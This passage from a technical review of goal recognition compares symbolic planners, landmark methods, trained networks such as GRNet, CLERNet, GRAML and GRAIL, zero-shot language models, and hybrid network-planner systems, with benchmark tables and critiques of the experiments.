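| Driverlog | 50.9, 48.3 | 57.6, 48.7 | 59.8, 55.3 | 59.5, 53.8 |
| Logistics | 49.5, 48.6 | 58.5, 51.7 | 56.8, 49.8 | 55.0, 51.7 |
| Satellite | 72.5, 69.8 | 66.8, 60.3 | 70.2, 68.0 | 70.1, 68.5 |
| Zenotravel | 57.7, 56.8 | 69.2, 66.3 | 75.2, 71.0 | 75.4, 71.7 |
| Average | 52.9, 51.1 | 57.1, 50.9 | 59.4, 54.8 | 59.8, 56.0 |

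The better CLERNet version leads the symbolic method by 6.9 points on the ranked-first measure and 4.9 on convergence. GRNet leads on ranked-first but not on convergence, because it switches away from the correct goal more often, at 6.2% of steps, compared with 3.8% for CLERNet and 1.8% for the symbolic method. Landmark scores never fall as the agent acts, which may explain why the symbolic method's answers are so stable.

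The difference in speed is much larger. The symbolic method takes 920 milliseconds per step on average, while both networks take about 6, after roughly an hour of training per domain. A second per answer is fast enough for watching someone stack blocks by hand, but may be too slow against an automated attack on a computer network.

The symbolic method kept its overall lead in Satellite, although its advantage over CLERNet there isn't statistically significant. With only the first 10% of the plan visible, it was the most accurate method in both Satellite and Depots. Serina and colleagues think landmarks supply information that so few actions can't. Before the agent moves, a landmark recogniser computes from the initial state what each goal still requires, so it can match even the first action against a separate list of requirements for each goal. CLERNet uses the initial state only to add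 a bonus of 0.1 per fact, and in Satellite this bonus didn't change which goal ranked first.

In Logistics, GRNet ranked the correct goal first most often, followed by the Cumulative version of CLERNet and then the Proximity version. GRNet's lead was largest early in the plan. The training labels may explain this order. One truck journey can serve several packages, but the Proximity rule takes its label from only one later action, whereas GRNet learns from the full goal. This explanation is tentative because the convergence results don't follow the same order.

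The size of the networks' lead also depends on which symbolic method they are compared with. Serina and colleagues call theirs ORL and attribute it to Vered and colleagues, but don't specify which version they ran. The initials fit "Online Recognition with Landmarks", the version that never calls a planner. In four of these six domains (all except Logistics and Satellite), both versions with a planner had timed out in the 2018 tests. In Logistics and Satellite, combining a planner with landmarks raised the ranked-first score by more than eight points over landmarks alone. A similar gain here would roughly cancel GRNet's lead in Logistics and widen the symbolic lead in Satellite. The results therefore show that the networks usually beat a fast landmark method, but not how they compare with stronger symbolic methods.

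### A value table for every goal

CLERNet learns once per domain. Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi (2022), in *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning*, took the opposite approach with GRAQL, which learns afresh for every candidate goal. It uses Q-learning, a form of reinforcement learning in which a program tries out actions in a simulator and records how well they work. The result is a table with a value Q(s, a) for each action a in each state s. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 100, and each step of delay reduces the value by 10%. An action that can lead to the goal in n steps, counting the action itself, therefore has an ideal value of

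Q(s, a) = 100 × 0.9^(n−1)

GRAQL needs a simulator but no written description of the actions. To recognise a goal, it can add up the values of the observed actions in each goal's table and pick the goal with the highest sum. With perfectly learned tables, the first three actions of the four-block plan add up to 197.6 for both goals. Stack B A then adds 81 for goal 1, which is two actions away, and 65.6 for goal 2, which is four away. The tables, learned by trial and error, thus contain much the same information as the plan costs in the symbolic methods.

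Serina and colleagues compared GRAQL with CLERNet on two sets of ten blocks problems:

| | 5–6 blocks, 4 goals | 8–11 blocks, 20 goals |
|---|---|---|
| GRAQL: ranked first, convergence | 82.9, 82.9 | 0.0, 0.0 |
| CLERNet: ranked first, convergence | 48.8, 47.5 | 48.8, 32.5 |
| GRAQL: training per problem | 7 s | 4,420 s |
| GRAQL: recognition time | 0.08 s | 22 s |
| CLERNet: recognition time | 0.02 s | 0.01 s |

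GRAQL's performance collapsed on the larger problems, probably because it learned almost nothing from its practice attempts. Six blocks can be arranged on a table in 4,051 ways, and 11 blocks in about 824 million. By default, GRAQL makes only 500 attempts per goal and gets no reward until one of them reaches the goal. Raising the number of attempts to 10,000 and then 30,000 didn't help.

GRAQL's score of zero suggests that it had no useful information, not that it was worse than random guessing, which would average 5% with 20 goals. If all the tables are empty, every goal ties, and GRAQL's published procedure returns the last goal on the list. With ten problems, there is a 60% chance that this is never the true goal.

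Besides having more blocks, the larger problems have 20 goals rather than four, and their plans are suboptimal, while those in the small set are optimal. CLERNet scores 48.8% on both sets, but random guessing would score 25% with four goals and 5% with 20. Its weak result on the small problems may be partly because Amado and colleagues deliberately chose similar goals for them.

Training on each problem separately can improve recognition when the problem is small and the same goals come up repeatedly. After seven seconds of training, GRAQL scored 34 points higher than a network trained on a whole domain. But a planner with a domain model can compute exact plan costs for five or six blocks without any training, so the fairest baseline for GRAQL on these problems would be a cost-based recogniser, which this comparison didn't include.

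On larger problems, starting again takes too long to be practical. GRAQL spent 74 minutes training for each problem in the second set, more than CLERNet needs to train for the entire domain (not counting the time to generate its training plans). At that rate, each new candidate goal would add almost four minutes. *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization* (Nageris, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2025) replaces the tables with neural networks that learn which actions to take. A network doesn't need a separate entry for every state, so this avoids the large tables, but the method still has to train a set of networks before it can recognise any goals.

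## When the map, the goals or the agent's habits are new

Most of the networks described so far faced test problems much like their training examples. In practice, a building gets a new entrance, a cook tries a new recipe, or a commuter switches to another route. Symbolic and learned recognisers should cope differently with each kind of change:

| What is new | Cost-based recogniser | Trained network |
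|---|---|---|
| The map | Needs the new map, then recomputes path costs | Usually needs example paths from the new map |
| The list of goals | Needs a description of each new goal | Needs examples of each new goal, unless its outputs already cover the goal's facts |
| The agent's habits | Ranks the goals as before, whether or not the costs reflect the habits | Can learn the habits, but needs new examples when they change |

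### New maps

For a new map, Masters and Sardina's shortcut needs only a new table of path lengths, which takes seconds to compute. What a network has learned about one map's corners and destinations transfers less easily. Even Maynard and colleagues' multi-map network was no better than guessing when given only the beginning of a path.

Duhamel, Maynard and Kabanza (2020), in *A Transfer Learning Method for Goal Recognition Exploiting Cross-Domain Spatial Features*, made an early attempt to carry over some of what a network had learned. They borrowed the idea from image recognition, where the first layers of a convolutional network tend to detect edges and simple shapes that are useful for almost any picture. Their method has four steps:

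1. Draw each problem as an image of 512 by 512 pixels, with five channels for walls, observed positions, the starting point, the ten possible destinations and free cells.
2. Train a network with seven convolutional layers and a softmax output on 16,000 examples from one map.
3. Copy the network and freeze its first few layers, so that further training can't change their weights.
4. Train the other layers on a few examples from the new map.

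The examples for step 4 come in "shots". One shot is 40 examples, four for each of the ten destinations, with 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the path visible. Duhamel and colleagues tested the method on five new maps. The network did poorly with one shot, but with four or five (160 or 200 examples) it was almost as accurate as a network fully trained on the new map. Ten shots brought no further improvement.

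With no examples from the new map, accuracy was no better than chance. The input format makes this unavoidable because all ten destinations share one channel of the image, which doesn't show how they are numbered. Even a network that always found the right destination on a new map would have no way to match it to the correct output.

Freezing too few or too many layers hurt accuracy. Duhamel and colleagues suggest that an unfrozen network has too many weights to adjust with so few examples. But freezing layers would barely reduce that number if the final layer connects to every pixel, as the description implies. That layer would have about 40 million weights and was retrained every time, while the seven convolutional layers have fewer than 15,000 in total. The researchers' other explanation, that retraining the first layers spoils filters that already work, seems more likely.

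The experiment does not compare the transferred network with one trained from scratch on the same 200 examples, or with a cost-based recogniser, which needs no example paths. Without these comparisons, it is unclear how useful the transfer is. Maynard and colleagues' networks learned a smaller map from 100 paths, so a few hundred examples might be enough without transfer.

Changing the input can remove the need for retraining. In *Imagination-Augmented Deep Learning for Goal Recognition*, Duhamel and colleagues trained an LSTM on how much each step changed the agent's straight-line distance to each of five destinations. These changes in distance mean the same thing on any map and show which output corresponds to which destination. They trained the LSTM on 10,000 generated examples and tested it on new arrangements of walls, starting points and destinations. It was less accurate than Masters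 and Sardina's shortcut on grids of 16 by 16 cells, perhaps because straight-line distance ignores walls, but more accurate on grids of 128 by 128 cells. However, the same randomised route-finder produced the training and test paths, so some of that lead may come from patterns in how that route-finder chooses paths.

### New goals

Adding a goal to a symbolic recogniser means writing down the facts that define it. Ramírez and Geffner's 2010 method then needs two more planner calls for each set of observations, and a landmark recogniser must find one more set of landmarks. GRNet can also rank a new goal without retraining if its outputs already cover the goal's facts.

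This doesn't help when goals are hard to describe as a list of facts, such as the exact point a robot arm is reaching for. Recognisers based on reinforcement learning can handle such goals, but the basic methods train a new policy (a rule that chooses an action in every state) for each one. Elhadad and Mirsky (2025), in *General Dynamic Goal Recognition*, distinguish three levels of difficulty: a small set of goals in one domain, many changing goals in one domain, and changing goals across several domains.

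For the middle level, they train one "goal-conditioned" policy, which takes the goal as an input and so works for any point in the domain. In a maze of four rooms, this took about two million training updates. A policy for a single destination took 200,000 to 300,000 updates in one run, but in another it still hadn't learned the task after two million. If every single-goal policy learned as fast as in the successful run, training seven to ten of them would take about as many updates as training the general policy. The experiment doesn't measure how accurately the policies recognise goals.

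### Comparing traces instead of classifying them

Shamir and Mirsky (2025), in *GRAML*, use metric learning, in which a network learns to measure how similar two examples are. Face recognition often works this way. A phone can recognise a new owner from a few photos because its network has learned to compare faces in general. GRAML compares traces, which here are sequences of states and actions, and it works in three phases:

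1. **Domain learning.** Train simulated agents to reach a set of practice goals, and record many pairs of traces. Label a pair 1 if both traces lead to the same goal and 0 if they don't. Train an LSTM to turn each trace into a list of numbers, so that traces to the same goal get similar lists.
2. **Goal adaptation.** When a new list of goals arrives, get at least one example trace for each goal.
3. **Inference.** Run the observed trace and the example traces through the LSTM, and return the goal whose examples are most similar on average.

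The similarity of two lists v and w is

similarity = exp(−Σ |v_i − w_i|)

Suppose the LSTM turns the observed trace into (0.2, 0.5), the example for goal 1 into (0.3, 0.4) and the example for goal 2 into (1.0, 1.2). The differences add up to 0.2 for goal 1 and 1.5 for goal 2. The similarities are therefore 0.82 and 0.22, and GRAML returns goal 1. No part of the network is specific to one goal, so adding a goal requires a new example but no further training.

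The example traces can come from an expert, a planner or a goal-conditioned policy. Shamir and Mirsky found that GRAML was more accurate when they first cut the examples to the length of the observed trace. This seems sensible, since the beginning of one path should resemble the beginning of another more than a complete path.

GRAML was tested on six simulated environments with three to nine candidate goals, and was given one example per goal. It was compared with GRAQL, which learns a value table for each goal, and DRACO, the neural network version by Nageris and colleagues. GC-DRACO is a variant of DRACO with one goal-conditioned policy. Each cell gives GRAML's percentage accuracy, then that of the method it was compared with. The observations in the first two results columns cover the beginning of the path without gaps, while those in the next two can have gaps anywhere.

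| Environment (rival) | First 30% | First 70% | 30%, gaps | 70%, gaps | Whole path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid mazes (GRAQL) | 35, 40 | 55, 58 | 63, 66 | 83, 84 | 82, 90 |
| Continuous mazes (DRACO) | 51, 50 | 83, 82 | 75, 81 | 78, 84 | 80, 84 |
| Parking a car (GC-DRACO) | 43, 42 | 76, 54 | 84, 55 | 88, 66 | 89, 71 |
| Robot arm (GC-DRACO) | 45, 35 | 82, 79 | 83, 82 | 92, 94 | 92, 95 |

In the mazes, GRAML is usually a few points behind rivals that trained on the exact goals in the test. With the robot arm, GRAML clearly leads its rival when only the first 30% or 50% of the path is visible (74% to 56% at 50%), but otherwise the two are close. Its largest leads are in parking, where GC-DRACO is weak even when the whole path is visible. GC-DRACO's single policy may never have learned to park well, and a separate policy for each goal might have done better. Training separate policies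 for five goals took DRACO ten hours.

GRAML's main advantage is how quickly it adapts to a new list of goals. Adapting took 36 seconds in parking and 87 seconds with the robot arm, while every method it was compared with exceeded the two-hour limit. In the mazes, GRAML's reported adaptation time is zero because an expert supplied the examples, but this leaves out the expert's time. GC-DRACO's timeout is also odd, since it is described as learning its policy before it receives the goals.

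The practice goals need to cover the area where new goals may appear. In the parking environment, accuracy rose with the number of practice goals and fell as the number of candidate goals grew. Shamir and Mirsky warn that the network may fail in parts of the environment that the practice traces never visited. A cost-based recogniser with a correct model doesn't have this weakness.

The tests don't include a cost-based recogniser, although the grid mazes would suit one well. When no expert was available in the mazes, GRAML's planner took about 75 seconds to produce an example for each goal. The larger maze has only 13 by 13 cells, so an ordinary route-finder could compute every path length in well under a second. Planning is harder for the robot arm and the car, which move continuously, so GRAML's approach is more attractive for them.

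### Learning an agent's habits

Suppose a shop is north-east of someone's home and their workplace is south-east. The person always walks to the shop through a park to the north, although going east first would be just as short. If they set off east, they are probably going to work, but a recogniser that uses only distances can't distinguish the two goals.

Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2026), in *GRAIL*, use this example to argue for imitation learning, which trains a policy to copy recorded behaviour. GRAQL and DRACO learn how to reach each goal efficiently, whereas GRAIL learns how the observed agent tends to reach it. It has one policy for each candidate goal, and Elhadad and colleagues tried three ways of training them:

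- Behavioural cloning treats each recorded state and action as a labelled example, as in ordinary classification.
- GAIL (generative adversarial imitation learning) trains the policy to produce paths that a second network can't distinguish from the recorded ones.
- AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning) works in a similar way but also learns a reward that would explain the behaviour.

To recognise a goal, GRAIL compares the T observed actions with the actions that each policy π_g would have chosen:

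score(g) = −(1/T) Σ ‖π_g(s_t) − a_t‖²

Here s_t is the state at step t and a_t is the observed action. The inferred goal is the one with the highest score, meaning the smallest average error.

Elhadad and colleagues built a version of the park example on a small grid. The agent starts at the left edge, and the two goals are in the top right and bottom right corners. It always goes north and then east to the top goal, and east and then south to the bottom one. All three versions of GRAIL identified the goal perfectly from the first 20% to 40% of the path. GRAQL had an F1 score of about 0.3 to 0.5. (F1 combines how often the returned goals are right with how often the true goals are found, and 1 is perfect.)

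The perfect score isn't surprising. The paper describes a fixed starting point and one preferred route to each goal, so the test paths were probably almost identical to the training paths. The result confirms that imitation can capture a completely regular habit, but it doesn't show what happens when the habit changes, or how many examples would be needed for someone with less regular habits.

In a second test, the agent followed an efficient path but made pointless left and right turns before each action. The table gives F1 scores for this behaviour and for ordinary shortest paths. "Cloning" and "GAIL" are two versions of GRAIL.

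| Goals, share of path seen | Turns: GRAQL | Turns: cloning | Turns: GAIL | Shortest: GRAQL | Shortest: cloning | Shortest: GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 goals, 10% | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.57 | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| 2 goals, 30% | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.87 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
| 4 goals, 10% | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.64 |
| 4 goals, 30% | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| 6 goals, 10% | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.58 |
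| 6 goals, 30% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.92 |

With six goals and 30% of the path visible, the turns lower GRAQL's score from 0.87 to 0.57, while cloning scores slightly higher than it does on shortest paths. GRAQL scores higher than both versions of GRAIL on shortest paths when there are two or four goals. Each result comes from ten runs with only three test paths per goal, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

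Elhadad and colleagues tested recognisers on a simulated robot arm with four possible goals. They added random noise to the arm's movements and showed the recognisers only 2% of each path. Behavioural cloning did best, and GRAIL's F1 score was up to about 0.4 higher than DRACO's.

Behavioural cloning also takes little data and time to train. On the grid, it needed seven recorded paths and about five seconds per goal, compared with about 300 seconds for GRAQL. But each new goal needs its own recordings of the agent pursuing it, so GRAIL is somewhat less flexible than GRAML.

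### What these tests show about cost-based methods

Elhadad and colleagues compare GRAIL only with recognisers based on reinforcement learning, although they criticise planning methods for also assuming that agents behave efficiently. An exact cost-based recogniser should do better than GRAQL did in both grid tests.

In the park test, a first step north shortens the agent's path to the top goal and lengthens its path to the bottom one, so exact path costs identify the top goal at once. When the agent goes east, the two goals tie. Breaking ties at random would give 75% accuracy and an F1 score of about 0.73, well above GRAQL's 0.3 to 0.5, so GRAQL's low score must have a cause besides ignoring the habit. Its training mostly covered routes that went east first, so its values for going north were probably inaccurate.

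The pointless turns shouldn't affect a cost-based ranking much either. A left turn followed by a right turn leaves the agent where it was, so it adds the same cost to every goal. GRAQL evaluates each action separately, and most of the turns are poor choices for any goal.

Plan lengths alone can't break the tie between the walker's possible destinations after a step east in the park test. But someone who knows about the walker's habit can add it to the model by giving the park a lower cost. The recogniser would then expect a detour through the park on the way to other destinations too, whereas GRAIL would need recordings for each of them. The difficulty is knowing about the habit and choosing the right cost.

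A model-based recogniser can also allow for an agent that plans badly. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020) model an agent that searches for a plan until a randomly chosen search budget runs out, carries out the partial plan, and then plans again. Their recogniser keeps many guesses, each with a goal and a partial plan, and gives more weight to those that match what the agent does.

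In one of their examples, an agent wants a blue gem behind locked doors. It uses its first key on the nearest door and can then no longer reach the gem. Ramírez and Geffner's method would rule out the blue gem, because no plan that fits the observations leads to it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' method correctly infers that the blue gem is the goal, since an agent that doesn't plan far enough ahead could easily make this mistake.

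They also tested the method on plans by five people. Three quarters of the way through a plan, it ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the gem domain, which has three goals, and 73% of the time in a blocks domain where the goals were five words. For simulated agents that followed the method's assumptions, the figures were 73% and 87%. Each step took about one second on average with the gems and four with the blocks. They compared the method with inverse reinforcement learning, which is also model-based, so the results don't show whether a trained network would do better.

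The limited-foresight model allows for an agent's mistakes, but not for a fixed preference, such as always choosing the park over an equally good route. To predict that preference, it would also need suitable action costs or examples of the agent's behaviour.

### Language models without training in the domain

Language models can be used in new domains without a planner or labelled examples. Gusmão and colleagues gave four models the PDDL files and the observed actions. They asked each model to score the candidate goals so that the scores added up to one, then name the highest-scoring goal or goals, and finally give an explanation. This was a "zero-shot" test, with no worked examples in the prompt and no extra training for the task.

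The test problems came from four domains in the public dataset: blocks, campus, Driverlog and dock robots. Blocks problems make up 57% of the total at every level below full observability, so they influence the averages most. With 10% of the plan visible, GPT-OSS-20B seems far better than the landmark recogniser, with 67.3% accuracy compared with 44.8%. GPT-5.4, then OpenAI's most advanced model, is also slightly ahead of the recogniser at 47.3%.

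These figures give full credit for any set of goals that contains the true one, and three of the four language models returned between four and five goals on average. The table therefore also shows how often picking the same number of goals at random in each domain would include the true one. It leaves out the fourth model, Qwen 3.5-9B, because it usually returned no goals.

| Recogniser | Goals returned, 10% seen | Accuracy, 10% | Random sets, 10% | 1/k credit, 10% | Accuracy, 100% | 1/k credit, 100% |
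|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | 1.3 | 44.8% | 12% | 39.4% | 98.8% | 89.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.9 | 67.3% | 40% | 27.6% | 96.9% | 94.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 47.3% | 33% | 14.9% | 78.5% | 66.3% |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 44.3% | 32% | 16.4% | 44.8% | 32.1% |

GPT-5.4 would reach 33% accuracy by picking random sets of goals of the same size, so most of its 47.3% comes from returning many goals. If a correct answer that lists k goals earns only 1/k credit, GPT-5.4 scores 14.9%, while naming one goal at random would score about 10%. On this measure, the landmark recogniser scores much higher than all the models when little of the plan is visible, but GPT-OSS scores higher than the recogniser when the whole plan is visible.

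The number of goals returned also explains why GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 47.3% to 37.1% when the visible share of the plan rose from 10% to 30%, although more evidence should help. Over that range, the model made better use of the evidence, and its 1/k score rose from 14.9% to 22.4%, but the average number of goals it returned fell from 4.6 to 2.0.

GPT-5.4 did worst in the dock domain, which has long plans. With 30% of the plan visible, its 1/k score was 15%, about the same as guessing. With every action visible, its accuracy was 54%, compared with 93% for both GPT-OSS and landmarks.

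In a rough comparison on the public blocks problems with 30% of the plan visible, GRNet, a trained network, identified the right goal 49% of the time, while GPT-OSS has a 1/k score of 33%. However, GRNet needed 55,000 training examples from this domain, while GPT-OSS needed only the PDDL files.

GPT-OSS, a small model that runs on a single graphics card, surprisingly did better than GPT-5.4, probably in part because it wrote much more before finishing its answer. GPT-OSS generated between about 6,800 and 11,200 tokens (pieces of words) per problem, while GPT-5.4 generated only about 1,200. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason before answering, generated about 900, so GPT-5.4 probably did little or no hidden reasoning in these tests, and its scores may be well below what it could achieve.

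### Errors in the models' explanations

Gusmão and colleagues also read the models' explanations for some of the blocks problems. They found several kinds of error:

- **Explanations that contradict the problem or the scores.** GPT-4o gave every goal the same score because, it wrote, none of them mentioned block D on the table or in a distinctive position. Several goals did involve D.
- **Treating a halfway point as the end.** GPT-OSS often worked out which facts were true after the observed actions and chose the goal that matched best. This works for a complete plan, but in one case it picked a tower that the agent had built only as an intermediate step.
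- **Expecting more actions after the end.** GPT-5.4 saw a complete four-action plan that put C on U and U on T. One candidate goal matched this tower exactly, but the model chose a taller one because it assumed that the agent was still building.
- **Losing track of a long plan.** With all the actions visible, GPT-5.4 put one block in the wrong place in a tower of ten.
- **Giving no usable answer.** Besides returning empty answers, Qwen sometimes declared the plan impossible and stopped.

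The prompt probably caused some of these errors, because it didn't mention that actions could be missing. A record with gaps may show the agent picking up two blocks in a row, which would be impossible if the record were complete. Qwen flagged such a record as invalid, which was correct given the prompt. GPT-OSS once scored all 21 goals equally for the same reason. GPT-5.4 sometimes found the right goal despite the gaps.

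The order of the candidate goals also mattered. All the models gave less attention to goals in the middle of the list, and GPT-4o tended to favour the first. A planner's costs and a landmark recogniser's scores don't depend on this order, except when a program uses it to break ties. Shuffling the list several times and averaging the scores would reduce this effect, but it would multiply the cost, which was one to two cents per problem for the commercial models.

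The explanations are also limited evidence of how the models reached their answers. Each model had to write its scores first, so its explanation may be an after-the-fact justification. Gusmão and colleagues suggest asking for the reasoning before the scores, which could also improve accuracy. They also propose testing the models with meaningless names in place of the familiar ones in the PDDL files. In earlier studies of planning, this change made language models much less accurate, which suggests that they had relied on prior knowledge of blocks or trucks. It would not affect a symbolic recogniser, which uses names only as labels.

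Developers have released stronger models since these tests, so the results don't show what current language models can do. A new test should also tell the models that actions may be missing and let them reason before they score the goals.

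## Combining a network with a planner

GRNet answers in a fraction of a second but can assign high confidence to a wrong goal. An exact planner never rejects the true goal of an agent that follows an optimal plan, but it may need hours. Researchers have combined the two approaches by having a planner check a network's answers, by giving a network the planner's costs as input, and by using a network to repair the observations before a symbolic method ranks the goals.

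### A network that answers and a planner that checks

*Fast and Slow Goal Recognition* takes its name from Daniel Kahneman's book about quick intuition and slow reasoning. *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (2021) had already turned this idea into a general design. A fast solver answers from past experience, and a "metacognitive" component then decides whether to accept the answer or start a slower solver. Chiari and colleagues use GRNet as the fast solver and Ramírez and Geffner's exact 2009 test as the slow one. The program works like this:

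1. Average the network's scores for the facts in each candidate goal, and find the best goal and the runner-up.
2. Compute the confidence, which is the gap between these two averages. It has to exceed 0.08 divided by the number of facts in the best goal.
3. Compute the experience. Take the facts in the best goal that the network scores above 0.5, and look up how often the network was right when it predicted each of them on separate validation problems. The average has to exceed 0.8.
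4. If both tests succeed, return the network's goal. If only the experience test succeeds, have the planner check the goals that are almost level with the best one. If the experience test fails, have the planner check every goal.
5. If the planner returns nothing, fall back on the network's goal.

Chiari's thesis gives an example with two goals of two facts each. The network gives "C is on B" a score of 0.810 and "F is on C" a score of 0.017, so goal 1 averages 0.41. Goal 2 averages almost zero, so the gap between them is far above the required 0.04. The program also checks experience, which is how often the network's past predictions of a fact were right. It checks this only for "C is on B", because the other score is below 0.5. The program accepts goal 1 if past predictions of this fact were right 82% of the time, but calls the planner if they were right only 19% of the time, however large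 the gap.

The second test is included because a network can assign high confidence to a wrong answer. But the test uses the same experience score for a fact whether the network has received three actions or ten, even though its predictions of that fact may be reliable late in a plan and little better than guesses early on.

The confidence test is also easy to pass, since the required gap is just 0.008 for a goal with ten facts. In the Depots domain, doubling the test's constant from 0.08 to 0.16 raised the combined system's accuracy from 90.1% to 91.3% and added only 25 seconds to the average time of 364 seconds. Requiring an experience of 0.9 instead of 0.8 added 143 seconds but raised accuracy by only 0.2 points. With a half-trained network (12,000 plans), the stricter experience test was more useful. It raised accuracy from 86.3% to 90.0%, but increased the time from 2,607 to 3,711 seconds.

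### GRNet against exact planning

These experiments give the most direct comparison of GRNet with exact planning. Each cell in the table gives the results with 30%, 50% and 70% of the plan visible. The network had trained on 24,000 plans. The planner had to solve two planning problems per candidate goal and could spend up to 30 minutes on each problem. A tie among k goals earns 1/k credit.

| Domain | Network, % | Planner, % | Combined, % | Planner, minutes | Combined, minutes |
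|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 46.3, 62.9, 77.0 | 62.5, 79.6, 88.1 | 67.7, 77.8, 87.0 | 152, 183, 202 | 55, 42, 37 |
| Depots | 58.7, 77.1, 87.4 | 85.4, 94.2, 97.3 | 82.4, 92.3, 95.5 | 69, 72, 75 | 14, 3, 1.2 |
| Logistics | 59.1, 71.2, 81.8 | 62.4, 66.5, 67.9 | 74.5, 78.7, 79.8 | 177, 174, 173 | 69, 50, 50 |
| Zenotravel | 75.5, 87.3, 94.8 | 92.7, 97.2, 98.9 | 88.5, 93.4, 97.6 | 83, 93, 100 | 10, 1.2, 0.2 |

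At 30% observability, the planner is more accurate than the network in all four domains, by 27 points in Depots and 17 in Zenotravel. Although GRNet outperforms landmark scoring, it extracts much less information about the goal than the observed actions and the domain model contain, at least when the agent plans optimally.

In Logistics, the network overtakes the planner at 50% and 70%. The planner often ran out of time in this domain, which explains both the network's lead and why extra observations hardly helped the planner. All the test plans are optimal, so the exact test always keeps the true goal when it finishes, and the planner can lose credit only through ties and unfinished runs.

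The combined system was much faster than the planner in Depots and Zenotravel and kept most of its accuracy. With 70% of a Depots plan visible, it was about 60 times as fast as the planner alone and 1.8 points less accurate. It was more accurate than either component in Logistics at 30% and 50%, and in Blocks at 30%. Part of the gain comes from falling back on the network when the planner finds nothing. The shortened list of goals can also help by removing wrong goals that the planner would have left tied with the right one.

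With 70% of a Logistics plan visible, however, the combined system scored two points below the network alone, probably because it falls back on the network's answer only when the planner returns no goal. If the planner finishes checking a wrong goal but runs out of time on the true one, the system returns the wrong goal and discards the network's answer. Treating goals the planner has not finished checking as still possible would avoid this.

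Shortening the list of goals saves a lot of time. In Depots, the program accepted the network's answer in 68.6% of problems. If the planner had checked every goal in the rest at its usual speed, the average time per problem would have been about 23 minutes. The actual average was six minutes. The shorter lists probably account for most of the difference, unless the remaining problems were unusually easy.

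### What a shorter time limit does

Chiari and colleagues also tried lower limits for each planning problem. The table shows accuracy in percent, averaged over the three levels of observability.

| Domain | Network | Planner, 5 min | Combined, 5 min | Planner, 30 min | Combined, 30 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 62.1 | 69.9 | 73.8 | 76.7 | 77.5 |
| Depots | 74.4 | 90.6 | 89.4 | 92.3 | 90.1 |
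| Logistics | 70.7 | 60.8 | 75.1 | 65.6 | 77.7 |
| Zenotravel | 85.9 | 85.4 | 92.7 | 96.3 | 93.2 |

Shortening the time limit from 30 minutes to five lowers the planner's accuracy by up to 11 points, but the combined system's by less than four. In Zenotravel, the network and the planner are about equally accurate with the five-minute limit, and combining them raises accuracy by seven points. The shorter limit also reduces the combined system's average time in Zenotravel from almost four minutes to one. A 30-minute limit therefore seems a poor use of computing time in this domain once the network has been trained.

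The test plans are optimal, which favours the planner. An agent that wastes one observed move can make the exact test reject the true goal, so the planner's lead would shrink on ordinary behaviour. The test plans also favour the network, which could benefit from planner bias because Chiari and colleagues produced them in much the same way as the training plans. Neither method would necessarily be as accurate at inferring people's goals.

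### Learning from the planner's solutions

Whenever the planner runs, the program stores each optimal plan as a training example, labeled with the goal the planner was given. That label is correct even if the agent was pursuing a different goal, so the program needs neither human labeling nor knowledge of the agent's true goal.

The program keeps the 960 most recent plans in one memory and up to 1,920 older ones in another. When the first memory is full, the program draws 960 plans at random from both, deletes some of their actions and continues training the network. The older plans are meant to prevent "catastrophic forgetting", in which a network loses earlier skills as it learns from new examples.

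An untrained network fails the experience test, so the system uses only the planner at first. In Depots, it still used only the planner after 6,000 plans, so its accuracy and time were exactly the planner's. In Zenotravel, 6,000 plans were enough to cut the average time at 70% observability from 100 minutes to two seconds, with an accuracy of 96.9% compared with the planner's 98.9%.

In the experiment, the training plans came from a large set of randomly generated problems. A system that learned only from plans its own planner produced would take much longer to collect enough of them. A blocks problem has about 20 candidate goals, and the planner runs twice for each, so one problem yields at most about 40 plans. Collecting 24,000 would take at least 600 problems, or about 75 days at the planner's average speed. Many of these plans would also share an initial state, so the network would learn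 less from them than from plans for unrelated problems.

New objects are also a problem. If a stored plan contains an action or fact outside the network's vocabulary, the program trains a new network from scratch on the two memories. These hold at most 2,880 plans, less than half as many as the Depots network was trained on, and that network was still useless. Adding one crate could therefore make the system rely on slow planning again for a long time, unless someone kept a larger archive.

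### Adding the two sets of scores

Chiari's thesis describes LGRNet, a much simpler combination that never calls a planner. It runs GRNet and the landmark recogniser of Pereira and colleagues, converts each set of scores with softmax, and adds the two results for each goal. In one example, the landmark scores for two goals are 0.85 and 0.28, which softmax turns into 0.639 and 0.361. GRNet's totals of 1.017 and 0.003 become 0.734 and 0.266. The sums are 1.373 and 0.627, so LGRNet picks goal 1.

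The table gives average accuracy over six domains, in percent, on the extended test set from the GRNet experiments:

| Plan observed | Landmarks | GRNet | LGRNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28 | 38 | 46 |
| 30% | 51 | 66 | 76 |
| 50% | 68 | 80 | 88 |
| 70% | 82 | 90 | 95 |
| 100% | 93 | 94 | 98 |

LGRNet beats both of its components, GRNet and landmark scores, in every domain at every level. That's a large gain from one addition, and it suggests that the two methods make different mistakes. GRNet doesn't use the initial state, while landmark scores don't use most of the order of the actions or anything that could be learned from past plans.

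On the smaller set of original public problems, the average gain over GRNet at 30% observability is about five points instead of ten. In Satellite with 70% of the plan visible, LGRNet scores 88%, while landmarks alone score 93%. Because the formula is fixed, it doesn't reduce GRNet's weight there, even though GRNet is the weaker component. It also gives GRNet more influence when goals contain many facts, because landmark scores differ by at most 1, while GRNet's totals for two ten-fact goals can differ by almost 10.

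Running the two components one after the other takes about 1.2 seconds. At 30% observability, LGRNet averages 75% over the four domains the two systems share, and the Fast and Slow system averages 78%. This comparison is rough because the test plans differ and LGRNet's network had more training data. Still, the addition is worth trying before spending hours on exact planning.

### Plan costs as inputs to a network

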